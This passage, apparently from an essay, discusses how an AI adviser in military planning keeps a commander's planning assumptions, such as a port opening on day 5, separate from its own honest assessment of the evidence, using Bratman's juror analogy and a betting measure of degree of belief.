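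The answer about the valley stays the same even if the commander overrules the adviser. A commander can accept the risk that a port stays closed, but can't decide that a person whose status is in doubt isn't a civilian. The adviser should continue to leave the premise about the valley out of targeting work and tell the commander and the legal adviser that it is doing so.

A record of an objection is useful only if people can read it. Three people told the Washington Post that the Pentagon removed the orders book documents from a widely used classified network after the leak about the Iran objections. A spokesman declined to discuss the change but didn't deny it. A headquarters may have good security reasons for restricting such a record, but the officers who plan on the assumption need to see the objection to it.

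### When someone asks what is true

If anyone with access to the evidence asks whether the port will open on day 5, the adviser should answer from the evidence, even if the commander has just overruled its objection. It could say, "It probably won't. The engineers put the chance at 30 per cent because divers have found mines. We are planning as if it will open because the commander directed us to." If nobody has made an estimate, the adviser should say so.

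Bratman describes a man whose close friend is accused of a terrible crime, with strong evidence against him. Out of loyalty, the man may take his friend's innocence for granted when planning the guest list for a dinner party, but he shouldn't do so if he is on the jury. An adviser who is asked directly whether the commander's assumption is true is in the juror's position, because the reasons for planning on the assumption, such as keeping the staff coordinated, aren't reasons to believe it.

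A bet can measure the difference between the adviser's belief and the plan's assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a standard account in which a person's degree of belief is the most they should pay for a bet that returns one dollar if a statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the adviser gives the port a 30 per cent chance of opening, that is 30 cents. The fuel timetable assumes the port will open, which would make the same bet worth the full dollar. An officer can therefore ask the adviser what the bet is worth. An answer well above 30 cents, without new evidence, suggests that the plan's assumption has affected the adviser's account of the facts.

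Sometimes the person asking isn't cleared to see the evidence, as when a battalion planner without access to the divers' report asks about the port. The adviser can say that the plan assumes an open port, that it can't discuss the evidence, and that the battalion should ask brigade before relying on the date. It shouldn't protect the secret by saying that the port will open.
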